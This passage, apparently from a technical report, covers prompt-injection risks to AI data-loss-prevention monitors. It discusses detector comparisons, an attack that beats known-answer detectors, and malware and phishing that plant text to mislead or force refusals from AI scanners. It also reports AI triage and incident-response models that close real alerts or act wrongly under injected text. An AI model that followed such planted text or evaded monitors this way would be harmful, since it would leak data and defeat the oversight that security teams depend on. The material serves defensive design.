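According to *CLASP* (2026), *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) showed that models trained to resist prompt attacks often learn superficial cues instead of recognising hostile intent, so they systematically refuse harmless inputs. A monitor with this fault might block a security team's report because the report quotes an attack.

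### Fixed-choice verdicts

A monitor needs only a few possible answers, so the program can prevent the model from giving any others. At each step it discards every token that doesn't belong to an approved verdict. The result is

verdict = the *v* in {allow, block, review} with the highest *P*(*v* | *I*, *T*)

where *I* is the operator's instructions, *T* is the traffic, and *P* is the probability the model gives to each verdict.

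Injected text then can't make the model print a customer record, write a link or call a tool, because none of these is on the list. With three choices, each verdict carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. But *T* is still part of the formula, so a false claim of approval in the traffic can raise the probability of "allow". The restriction also doesn't cover free text the monitor writes, such as an explanation for a reviewer, so a list of fixed reason codes is safer there.

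In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an intrusion detector that describes each network connection in words, retrieves similar records from a store of 2,000 labelled examples, and has a small Mistral model choose one of ten labels. They then injected text into one retrieved record. When the model had five records, the injection changed the label in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases, depending on the wording, but this rose to between 35% and 55% when the injected record was the only one.

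The detector's defence moved suspicious records further down the list, so it had no effect when the list contained only one record. With five records, it could make detection worse by disturbing the order of the clean ones. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.270 without an attack to 0.240 under an injection that claimed administrator authority, and to 0.161 when the defence was added.

The percentages may not generalize, because this detector was weak. A conventional machine learning model scored 0.678 on the same test cases. The contrast between one record and five is still useful for DLP. An uploaded document resembles the single record, since the sender may have written everything the model reads. Evidence from another source, such as a match with the real customer table, could serve the same purpose as the four clean records.

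### A monitor with no tools or memory

David C recommends that when a model reads someone else's text, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. For a DLP monitor, that person is the sender, so the model shouldn't be able to search the customer database, send email, change a policy or add a destination to the trusted list. If the monitor needs to compare an upload with the customer table, ordinary software can do the search and give the model only the number of matching rows.

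A monitor can do without tools more easily than an agent, which needs them to do its job. Rassul and Rashid cite CaMeL, a system that protects agents by tracking which data influenced each tool call but lowers the share of tasks they complete from 84% to 77%. A monitor that never calls tools avoids that loss. The server it runs on can be restricted too. Researchers at Cisco recommend blocking a model's outgoing connections by default and allowing only those it needs.

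Injected text that stays in a monitor's memory can affect its later verdicts. If the monitor keeps a chat history, an attacker can split instructions across several messages. An upload that the monitor wrongly allowed can also become an example of harmless traffic in a store of past verdicts. Apurba and colleagues tested a related attack by adding false "benign" examples to their detector's store. One or two had no effect, but at a poisoning rate of 30% the F1 score fell from 0.270 to 0.167. A DLP team can reduce this risk by storing only examples that a person has checked.

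Software outside the model can catch a customer list sent a few rows at a time by keeping a running total of matching rows, which contains no text that could influence the model. Removing the monitor's tools and memory does not protect its verdict, because the sender only needs it to answer "allow", whereas an attacker who hijacks an email agent still needs it to send something.

### Screening for injections

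A designer can also check the traffic for injections before the monitor reads it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) explains that rules are fast and precise on familiar attack phrases, and that trained classifiers handle rewording better but raise many false alarms on legitimate text about attacks. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

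In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared eight existing detectors with their own, also called PIShield. The table shows average results for PIShield and five of the existing detectors.

| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Injections missed | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's classifier | 10.1% | 75.9% | 0.01 |
| Meta's PromptGuard | 40.3% | 8.7% | 0.01 |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 70.2% | 0.01 |
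| PromptArmor (asks a general model) | 1.3% | 45.9% | 1.04 |
| DataSentinel (plants a test instruction) | 33.6% | 10.4% | 0.75 |
| PIShield | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.03 |

The researchers had an interest in PIShield doing well, and a detector's results depend heavily on the test texts. Still, each existing detector in the table either missed nearly half or more of the injections or flagged at least a third of the clean texts. At the example company, PromptGuard's average false alarm rate would produce about 400,000 false alarms a day, and even PIShield's would produce 5,000.

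Rassul and Rashid found that two ready-made classifiers flagged almost all Kurdish and Arabic text, whether or not it contained an attack. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) evaded six prominent detection systems, in some cases with 100% success.

A screen should therefore be able to raise the monitor's suspicion of a request but not lower it. If the screen finds an injection, the monitor can send the request for review. If the screen finds nothing, the monitor should judge the request as it would have without the screen.

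### Detectors that plant a test instruction

DataSentinel uses known-answer detection, which turns a model's vulnerability to injection into an alarm. It prompts a separate model to repeat a secret random key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the text to be checked. If that text is harmless, the model should return the key. If it contains an injection, the model will probably follow the injection instead, and the missing key raises the alarm. DataSentinel makes the alarm more sensitive by training this model to be easier to hijack.

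*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the approach has a structural flaw. The detector assumes that a model that returns the key hasn't followed the injected text. But the key and the injected text are in the same input, so an attacker who knows how the detector works can write an injection that gets the model to return the key. The attacker doesn't have to guess the key, which would have about 8 billion possible values if it were seven random letters.

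The researchers express the share of injections that such a detector misses as

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the probability that the model follows the test instruction despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows an injection written to produce the right answer. Making the model easier to hijack lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. In tests, DataSentinel caught less than 13% of the adapted injections for six of seven injected tasks, including under 2% for one, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation.

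More training on such attacks is unlikely to solve this. The model would have to obey injected instructions in general but disobey those that ask for the key, which an attacker can word in countless ways. Choudhary and colleagues trace the flaw to judging the model only by its output, not by how it got there.

### Reading the model's internal activations

PIShield examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It takes a vector *r* of these numbers from one layer, at the last token, where the model has combined information from everything before it. A simple classifier then calculates

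*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*r* + *b*))

and flags the text if *p* is above 0.5. Zou and colleagues learned the weights *w* and *b* from 20,000 texts, half of which contained an added instruction. The model itself, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, needed no further training and doesn't write an answer, which is why the check takes only 0.03 seconds. A monitor built on a closed model such as GPT-4 can't read that model's activations, but it can run a small open model alongside for this purpose.

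The researchers also tested PIShield against injected text that software had optimised with full access to the detector. PIShield missed 2% of the attacks on one dataset and none on the other three. This is encouraging, but each dataset had only 100 texts, and the software made only 100 rounds of changes to each. The software also used a method that tends to produce random-looking text. Google's training almost eliminated that kind of attack on Gemini 2.5, but attacks in ordinary language still succeeded up to 94.6% of the time, so PIShield also needs to be tested against optimised attacks in ordinary language.

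The bigger difficulty for DLP is that PIShield looks for instructions in text that should contain none. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag harmless instructions, and outgoing traffic is full of them. People email colleagues asking them to approve invoices, and practically every chatbot prompt is an instruction to a model. DataSentinel would have the same difficulty, because its model is trained to follow whatever instruction it finds. A DLP version would need new training data to separate instructions meant for the monitor from those meant for the recipient, and it would probably still miss false statements.

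*BASIS* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using two classifiers to determine separately whether the text contains an injection and whether the injection would work on this model. The classifiers read the model's attention, its internal measure of which parts of the text bear on which others. On six models and eight types of attack, this greatly reduced false alarms on injections that would have had no effect. For a DLP monitor, knowing whether an injection would work is more useful than knowing whether one is present. A security bulletin that quotes an attack contains an injection, but the monitor should let it through if the quotation doesn't change the verdict and the bulletin contains nothing confidential.

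### A second reader

If one monitor can be fooled, a company may want two, with either able to block. Suppose each misses 12% of the prohibited transfers it reads. If their errors are independent, both miss the same transfer 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time. If they err on exactly the same transfers, the second adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 12%. In general,

joint miss rate = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

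where *q* is the miss rate of each monitor and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *q* = 0.12 and a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 6.7%, nearly five times as many as the independent calculation suggests.

The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor flags 0.1% of the example company's harmless requests, or about 1,000 a day, the two together flag between 1,000 and 2,000. Requiring a majority or unanimous vote to block a request would reduce false alarms, but it lets misled monitors overrule one that is right, as happened with the panel of code reviewers in *ALIBI*.

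Two copies of the same model with the same input will probably make many of the same mistakes. A model from another developer should make somewhat different ones on ordinary traffic, but this may not help against an attacker who can keep trying. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds and extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Claude took longest. The test shows that changing the supplier doesn't remove the weakness, but the attacker faced each model separately, so it doesn't show that one text would defeat all three.

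Giving the second reader different input is more promising. In one defence that Shi and colleagues tested, a second model reads the user's request and the first model's response, but not the untrusted text. A DLP monitor can't copy this exactly, because it has to judge the untrusted text. But it could withhold the sender's explanations from its second reader and supply only facts that software has established, such as the destination, the number of valid card numbers and the number of rows that match the customer table.

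Fixed rules separate content from instructions most completely, because no wording in the traffic can change how they work. One automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defences, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was a filter in ordinary code that checked the model's responses, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The secrets were planted, so the filter could presumably search for known text. Exact data match can likewise search for known values from a customer table, but it can't recognise a paraphrased merger plan.

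Rules can fail too. Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield includes a rule that compares values such as bank account numbers with an approved list. In some of the few attacks that got past it, Llama 3.3 had put spaces in an account number, so the comparison failed. A language model would probably still have recognised the number. Combining a rule with a model is better than combining two models, because the rule tends to fail when data is reformatted, while the model tends to fail when the text is persuasive. Both can still miss the merger plan if the sender paraphrases it and convincingly claims that the news is already public.

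### Fix the model or contain it?

Security agencies and many researchers doubt that anyone can fix prompt injection inside the model. David C argues that training, marking and detection all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions that language models don't have. In this view, it is better to limit the damage with safeguards that don't use a language model, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The Cisco researchers similarly call injection a property to manage, because a model has to interpret text to be useful. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes rankings of software security risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of the technology's architecture. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026)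 reports that OWASP's latest list still ranks it first among risks to language model applications.

The AI laboratories put more effort into improving the model, but they don't promise a complete fix either. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses automated attackers to find weaknesses so that it can repair them before criminals use them. Shi and colleagues accept that training alone won't solve the problem and recommend defences at every level, but they argue that filters outside the model are brittle and leave the root cause in place.

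The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much to rely on the model. The laboratories can point to progress, including the drop from 92% to 18% on Google's older attacks and the zero successes against Claude Opus 4.6 in coding. The sceptics can answer that progress against known attacks is weak evidence of how models will handle new ones. Rassul and Rashid cite research by Nasr and others in which attackers who knew the defence got past all 12 systems tested, with success rates above 90%. Future models may do much better, but a buyer cannot know in advance which kinds of text will still work on them.

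For a DLP monitor, containment is harder than this debate suggests. Most of the advice concerns agents, which are much less dangerous without tools, but a monitor with no tools can still let out the customer database by giving one wrong verdict. The sceptics' advice therefore has to apply to the verdict too. Where software can recognise the data by an exact match, a rule should block it whatever the model answers. For secrets that only a language model can recognise, the company depends on the model's resistance to persuasion, so improvements in training matter most there.

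## Handling refusals, timeouts and false alarms

A monitor gives no usable verdict if its model refuses to answer, runs out of time or receives more text than it can read. The software around it must then either let the request through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). An attacker who knows that a monitor fails open can get a request through by causing one of these failures, without getting the model to answer "allow". An attacker can also cause so many alarms that the security team stops reading them.

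### How each failure appears in the records

| Failure | How it appears in the records | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A sentence declining the task, or the model provider's code for a safety block | Apply the fixed rules, then ask a second model |
| Timeout | No answer, and a duration equal to the time limit | Retry once, then follow the policy for that destination |
| Too much text | A normal verdict, but on fewer characters than the software extracted | Split the text and judge the rest |
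| Badly formatted answer | Text that matches none of the permitted verdicts | Retry once, allowing only the permitted verdicts |
| Flood of alarms | A growing queue in which many alarms share a sender or a passage of text | Group the alarms and review each group once |

Failures caused by too much text are the easiest of these to miss, because the log contains an ordinary verdict. The log can hide refusals too. If the program only accepts "allow", "block" or "review", a model that would have refused has to pick one of the three, and nobody reading the log can tell that it never judged the data. Adding a fourth choice, "cannot judge", makes many of these refusals visible.

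These failures also happen without an attacker. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported in August 2026 that it had tried 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work. It warned that a very capable model might spend half an hour on one log or fail to format its answer, and that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses. It recommends tracking the usable-answer rate, the share of requests that get an answer the software can act on. In the earlier table, this rate is 98% for the example company, so the monitor reads about 14,500 requests a day in full without judging them. About two of those are prohibited.

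Some departments will also get more refusals than others. A toxicology department, a hospital's psychiatric ward and a security team that writes about malware all send text that a cautious model may decline to discuss. Cisco Talos argues that security teams should therefore set their own safety limits instead of accepting the provider's. This is easier with an open model on the company's own hardware, although the company then has to keep the model fast enough and up to date. Either way, the team should count refusals by department before deciding how to handle them, because a rule that blocks everything the model refuses to assess could stop most of the toxicologists' work.

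### Malware and phishing aimed at AI readers

Criminals and state-backed groups already write text for the models that inspect their files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reviews 84 samples from four malware families, collected by Cisco Talos between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI readers, falsely describes the file as a prime number generator that doesn't need to be analysed. Over the next 15 months, Cisco Talos found the same comment in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors.

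Attackers have copied the trick, which shows that they think it is worth trying but not that it works. In Cisco Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That rate is far too high for a scanner that relies on a model alone, though an attacker with only one chance would still fail most of the time.

Other attackers try to provoke a refusal. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* described spyware that includes text on a forbidden subject, which a weak scanner may refuse to process before it reaches the malicious code. Conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the program does, still work. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported a similar case on August 31, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* gave a longer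 account on September 10. A Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had used a script against a target in Ukraine to install a program that downloads more malware. The script contained a comment with a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET, the security company that found the comment, calls it an attempt and does not name any scanner it stopped.

ESET also mentions a software package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's input before the malicious part. Splitting documents into pieces reduces the effect of such filler, but the company running the monitor pays for a verdict on every piece, so it needs a size limit and a policy for documents that exceed it.

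The most elaborate example is Gaslight, Mac malware that SentinelLABS discovered and described in *macOS.Gaslight* (2026). Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, on May 22, 2026, and SentinelLABS links it to North Korea with high confidence. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, exhausted memory and failed operations. The messages imitate the formatting of an AI analysis tool, and SentinelLABS thinks they are meant to make the tool abort, cut its work short or refuse. SentinelLABS analyzed the file but reported no test of the messages against a model. No conventional scanner on VirusTotal had flagged the sample by late June, but the messages can't explain that, because those scanners don't use a language model.

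Gaslight also steals data, which makes it the closest of these cases to DLP. It collects browser data and the Mac's password store and uploads them through the messaging service Telegram. It encrypts the upload and uses certificate pinning, so a traffic monitor would be unable to read the upload and pass it to the model. If the proxy lets connections through when inspection fails, the passwords leave the network. A company that doesn't use Telegram can block it.

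Planted text can also expose the attack. Koi, a security company, found a malicious package because its scanner flagged a sentence telling AI readers that the code was legitimate and tested. The program never used that sentence. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a file that opened with a large block of text addressed to the model. Without that text, a model would probably have flagged the long encoded string that followed, even if it couldn't decode it.

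Fetterman goes further and argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be readable. This is less reassuring for a DLP monitor that decodes traffic, since the text may become readable only after decoding, so the search for planted text should also run on the decoded version. The search will also find harmless matches, such as a colleague's email about prompt injection.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on October 7 that the security company Barracuda had analysed a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. The visible text in each email was meant to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, while hidden instructions were meant to make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. In another case, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add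 a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

There is good evidence that attackers are trying these methods, and some test evidence that the methods can work. None of these accounts describes a company whose defences failed because of them. The accounts also concern incoming files and emails, so the 35% figure can't be applied to an employee's upload.

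### Fail open or fail closed

Failing closed is the cheaper choice for a request when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*

where *p* is the probability that a request without a verdict is prohibited, *L* is the cost of letting a prohibited request out, and *D* is the cost of stopping a harmless one. Suppose an average leak costs $10,000 and an unnecessary stop costs $2 in lost time. The threshold is then about one prohibited request in 5,000. The example company's unjudged requests contain about one in 7,400, so on average it should fail open. If one in 500 unjudged requests to personal storage accounts is prohibited, it should fail closed there.

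The cause of the failure also changes *p*. A timeout during a busy hour, when hundreds of other requests also timed out, is weak evidence of an attack. A refusal is much more suspicious if it follows a paragraph about nuclear weapons at the top of a sales spreadsheet. An average value of *p* taken from accidental failures will be far too low for a sender who causes failures on purpose.

The monitor has not produced a verdict at this point, so the class of data has to be determined another way, such as from a match with the customer table, a confidentiality label or the system that produced the file. The table gives a suggested starting policy.

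| Destination | What is already known about the data | Without a verdict | Cost of wrongly letting it pass | Cost of wrongly stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll provider or other approved supplier | Nothing unusual for this supplier | Fail open, check again later | Usually small, since a contract covers the data | Late salaries or a failed backup |
| Approved supplier | Customer data that this supplier doesn't normally receive | Fail closed, send for review | A breach that the supplier may help to contain | A delayed project |
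| Hospital treating a shared patient | Patient records | Fail open, alert the privacy officer | A privacy breach between two hospitals | Delayed treatment |
| Public chatbot | No match and no label | Fail closed for files, open for short prompts | A secret that only a model could recognise gets out | The employee tries again |
| Public chatbot | A match or a label | Fail closed | Regulated data gets out, and the company may have to report it | The employee works without the chatbot |
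| Personal storage or webmail | Anything | Fail closed | The company may never get the data back | An annoyed employee |
| Unknown server | Anything, including unreadable data | Fail closed | Malware delivers the data to its author | A new supplier's site doesn't work until someone approves it |

The hospital example in the table shows that sensitive data doesn't always call for failing closed. The entry for short chatbot prompts is the weakest, because a merger plan fits in two sentences and no fixed rule will recognise it. A company with a merger under way should therefore fail closed on these prompts too, at least for the people who know about the merger.

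The kind of traffic also limits the choice. An email can wait in a queue for an hour without anyone noticing, but a browser upload times out within minutes, so the practical options for web traffic are to let the request through or to block it and tell the employee to try again. Rechecking a request after it has been sent helps only if the company can undo the transfer, for example by deleting a file from its own cloud storage.

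Holding a request for review is safer in DLP than in malware analysis. ESET points out that attackers could deliberately push cases into human review to gain time, and Cisco Talos makes the same point about refusals. Malware that is already running can do damage while an analyst reviews it, whereas a customer list in a held request stays inside the company. The delay mostly hurts employees whose harmless requests are in the same queue.

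A complete outage needs its own policy. If the model's provider goes down, failing closed everywhere blocks legitimate traffic across the company, while failing open everywhere lets anyone who notices send data out without the model checking it. The fixed rules should keep running in either case, and the company can fail closed only for the riskiest destinations until the model or a substitute is available. The company should also limit how much of the model's time any one sender can use. Otherwise an insider could overload the monitor with enormous documents and send out the customer database while everyone's requests are timing out.

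### Repeated attempts

A sender who gets past the monitor 12% of the time will usually succeed by trying again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* passes is

1 − (1 − 0.12)ⁿ

which is 72% for ten attempts. A request that passes because the monitor failed open counts as a success for the sender too. If another 10% of attempts end that way, the chance over ten attempts rises from 72% to 92%.

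With the same numbers, the defender does much better if someone acts on the first block. The monitor stops 88% of these senders on the first attempt, so if an investigation starts at once and prevents further attempts, their chance of getting through stays at 12%. Waiting for a third block raises it to 32%, and waiting for a fifth raises it to 47%. A program can make ten attempts in a few seconds, so the monitor should automatically hold the sender's other uploads to that destination until a person has looked at the blocked one.

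The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, resending a blocked upload achieves nothing. A sender who learns from each block may do better than the formula predicts. Some targets also resist far longer than others, as the repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

Companies can't investigate every block as a possible attack, since most come from careless employees or are false alarms. They can reserve the immediate response for blocks that show signs of intent, such as text addressed to a model, customer records under several layers of encoding, or a refusal followed by a slightly altered version of the same file. Barracuda likewise advises companies to watch for repeated injection attempts. Companies also have to record refusals and timeouts as failed attempts, or a sender can experiment with them unnoticed.

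### More alarms than people can read

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations can face more than 3,000 security alerts a day and that two-thirds of security operations centres can't keep up. AI hasn't clearly fixed this. In a survey of 536 IT and security professionals covered in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% described significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, especially false positives, failures to catch new threats and confident wrong answers.

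*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how analysts' limited attention affects detection in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Simple pattern rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When the analysts could tolerate only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. Detection fell because the real attacks were too far down the list for the analysts to reach, not because the rules had become worse at matching.

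In Canale's tests, a language model used to clear alarms removed 90% of the false alarms it read, but it also closed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. It closed more of these attacks when fields that the attacker controlled contained false cover stories. A company that adds a model to sort its DLP alarms therefore gives the sender a second model to mislead, and this one can cancel the first model's correct blocks.

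Canale's better design limits in advance which alerts the model may close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst, and the model can close others only when its stated confidence is at least 0.9. With this policy, the complete system found 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. Four-fifths of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and the model closed none of the other 25. On three new simulated worlds, the system found 57% of the attacks, and the model closed four. The system detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning, so the policy limits the damage the model can do but doesn't find attacks that the earlier stages miss.

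A DLP team can apply the principle by never letting a model close an alarm triggered by an exact match with the customer table. It can also copy Canale's grouping, which combines all alerts about one person or device within 24 hours into a single file for the analyst. A sender who causes a thousand alarms in that period then adds only one item to the queue. If the same planted text appears in messages from many employees, the team should group by that text instead.

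### Turning automatic blocking against the company

Automatic responses often do more than stop one request. They may suspend an account or cut a laptop off from the network, and an attacker can try to trigger them. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a study for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, defines this as an attack in its own right. The attacker produces activity that looks so clearly malicious that the defence locks people out.

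CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a test in which Enriquez built a network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intrusion across several of them. Microsoft Defender's automatic response disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, which made the whole domain inaccessible. This was one small network, so a company with 10,000 accounts would not necessarily lose them all.

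Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise the restrictions were automatic, so they took them for signs of a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. Clear labels on automatic actions would have prevented this mistake.

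Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but it recommends leaving automatic disruption on because a few extra minutes can matter a great deal in a real attack. Administrators can exclude particular users and devices, and Microsoft says security teams stay in control of bringing everything back online. To do that, they need an administrator account that still works, so a company needs at least one emergency account that no automatic rule can disable.

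Giving the decision to a model with tools may make matters worse. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models as incident responders on 40 simulated incidents each. The models could isolate computers, block web domains and reset users. They took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents, although they also identified the real threat whenever they acted. Obvious injected commands rarely influenced them, but injected text that fitted the situation steered an action in 15% to 25% of cases. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful.

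Suppose a DLP system suspends any account after three blocked messages. An outsider could send the support team an email full of fake card numbers. Each reply that quotes the email would trigger a block, and the team could lose access to its accounts in a morning. The safest automatic action is therefore the smallest one, stopping the request. Suspending an account should require stronger evidence, such as a match with real customer records, and the system should require a person's approval before it suspends more than a handful in an hour.

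### What the human reviewer reads

Reviewers usually get a short written explanation of why the monitor flagged a request. The model also writes this explanation, so injected text can distort it, as it distorted the log summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's experiments. A persuasive explanation may do more harm than none. Splunk's *Separating AI Hype from Reality for Defenders and Adversaries* warns that junior analysts are far less likely to question well-written reasoning, even when it is wrong. This is a vendor's opinion, but it is plausible, especially for reviewers with a long queue.

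Reviewers need the original content. The screen should show the file as the recipient would see it, next to the text that the software extracted, with hidden and decoded passages marked. It helps to show the monitor's explanation only after the reviewer has made a first judgement. In long documents, the software can jump to the rows that matched a rule so that reviewers don't have to search for them.

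Reviewers who see the original traffic will read patient records and salary lists that they would otherwise never open. A company can limit this exposure by masking most of each number, giving medical cases to a few trained people and logging who opened what. It can't eliminate the exposure, because a reviewer who reads only the model's account of the traffic can't check whether that account is right.

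IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) describes how the log entry for a blocked attempt can carry the attacker's text to an AI agent that reads the log later. If that agent can also change settings, the injection has reached a model with more permissions than the monitor. An assistant that helps reviewers search old DLP cases should therefore not be able to release held files or edit policies.

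## Limiting data loss without reading the content

A company can also limit leaks with controls that don't read the message, and instead use the request's destination, the account it uses, how much the sender has already sent, or where the data came from. Text in a document can't change these controls' decisions, and most of them work equally well on data that the monitor can't decode. But they disrupt more ordinary work than a good monitor does, because they can't distinguish a harmless file from a harmful one sent by the same route.

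### Permitted destinations

The simplest control is a list of the outside systems that a device may contact. A proxy or firewall checks the address of each request against the list and blocks any address that isn't on it. This stops malware from uploading data to its author's server, however well the data is encrypted.

Many companies instead list the sites they forbid. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Data in the AI Era* calls this "a losing battle" for AI tools because new ones appear constantly, and recommends blocking sensitive uploads by category of application. This takes less work than listing individual sites, but someone still has to classify each new one. A list of permitted sites blocks unknown sites by default, so a delay in reviewing one holds up employees rather than letting data out.

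Changing a firewall rule can take weeks or months in organisations with complex networks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association. An employee who has to submit a bid tomorrow won't wait that long and may send it from a personal phone, which the list doesn't cover. A company that adopts a strict list of approved destinations therefore needs a way to approve a single new one within about an hour.

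A list of permitted sites fails when one of them accepts uploads from anyone. If the list includes a public file-sharing service, an insider can open a personal account there, at the same address as the company's account. A site that only serves pages can also receive data, because the sender can put the data in the web address. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, point out that fetching a public page is usually acceptable unless the address contains confidential data, so a fixed list is either insecure or too restrictive. The data still has to reach someone who wants it, so a list of twenty suppliers is much safer than one that includes any service where a stranger can set up a page and read its visitor log.

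### Company accounts only

Some cloud services let a company block logins to personal accounts from its network. The company's proxy adds a line to each login request that identifies the company's account, and the service blocks logins to any other account. An employee can then use a storage service for work but can't upload a customer list to a personal account on it.

The proxy has to decrypt the login request to add the line, so this doesn't work for applications exempt from TLS inspection, such as Dropbox and iCloud in Microsoft's service. It also blocks some legitimate work, such as that of consultants, who often need to log in to a client's account. Each exception makes some data loss possible again.

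The company also has to restrict external sharing in the service's settings, or an insider can share files directly from the company's account. If the service checks the added line only when a person logs in, malware can avoid the check by using the attacker's own access key to upload files to the attacker's account at a permitted address. A buyer should test both routes.

### Separate network segments

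Segmentation divides a company's internal network into parts and allows only named connections between them. The customer database might accept connections only from the billing server and have no route to the internet. Malware on a salesperson's laptop then can't reach the database to copy it. Some products apply the same rule to individual programs. Akamai says its product blocks any connection that nobody has explicitly named.

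Ankrah (2026) tested micro-segmentation (fine-grained network segmentation) on a laboratory version of an older company network. It materially reduced the number of systems that could reach each other and shortened the time to contain an intrusion, with a manageable loss of performance. A SANS Institute study from October 2026 examined segmentation as a backstop for DLP. Gullickson (2026), in *When DLP Falls Short*, concluded that protection against AI-assisted data theft needs both defences that inspect content and network rules that apply regardless of which application is sending.

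Monitoring and segmentation fail for different reasons. A monitor can misclassify any file it reads, and segmentation reduces that risk by keeping files from reaching the internet connection. But segmentation doesn't protect data that people are supposed to have. An analyst who queries the customer database from a laptop with web access has a permitted path from the database to the internet, and so does an AI agent that can read the database and send email.

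Most of the work is finding out which connections the company needs. Old applications often depend on undocumented connections, and a missing rule can stop the monthly invoices. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping high-value data in few places and layering defenses so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Starting with the customer database and the servers that hold keys would give much of the benefit with far fewer rules.

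### Labels that stay with the data

A different approach, information-flow control, records where data came from and blocks it from being sent to anyone who isn't allowed to have it. Researchers have applied it to AI agents since 2025. *Parallax* (2026) gives a basic example in which an agent reads a file of credentials, writes them into a web address and requests the page. Each step looks normal on its own, but the system can block the request if it labels the credentials when the agent first reads them and keeps the label through every later step.

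One kind of label lists the people or systems allowed to read the data. When an agent makes a new document *z* from two sources, *x* and *y*, the system computes

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

and permits a transfer only if every recipient is in readers(*z*). Suppose sales staff and a mailing contractor may read the customer list, and sales staff and finance may read the price plan. Only sales staff may read a spreadsheet made from both. The calculation doesn't use the spreadsheet's text, so an encoded or encrypted copy gets the same label, as does a harmless-looking message written in a private code that no monitor could read.

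A second kind of label records whether the source is trusted. The company's own instructions are trusted, while web pages and emails from outside aren't. FIDES, a system from 2025, keeps a combined label, covering both kinds, for everything the agent's planning model has read so far. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES checks each tool call against this combined label and the labels of the tool's input data. CaMeL tracks individual values instead. It also separates planning from data processing, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains. A later system, SPIDES, labels the elements of a web page and checks them before the agent types or clicks.

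Ordinary code makes these checks. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) has the company register each sensitive record before the agent starts, along with its owner, category and permitted recipients. The checking code runs where the agent can't influence it, so it still works even if an attacker has thoroughly confused the agent about its task.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared such rules with a written instruction. When a prompt told the agent not to leak data, injected text got the data out in all five trials. Under each of three versions of the information-flow rules, it failed in all five. One rule let the agent read any file but blocked its emails once both untrusted text and sensitive data had entered its context. Five trials is very few, but a fixed rule gives the same result every time, so the bigger uncertainty is whether data is correctly labeled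 as untrusted or sensitive.

### Flowsh and the cost of tracking labels

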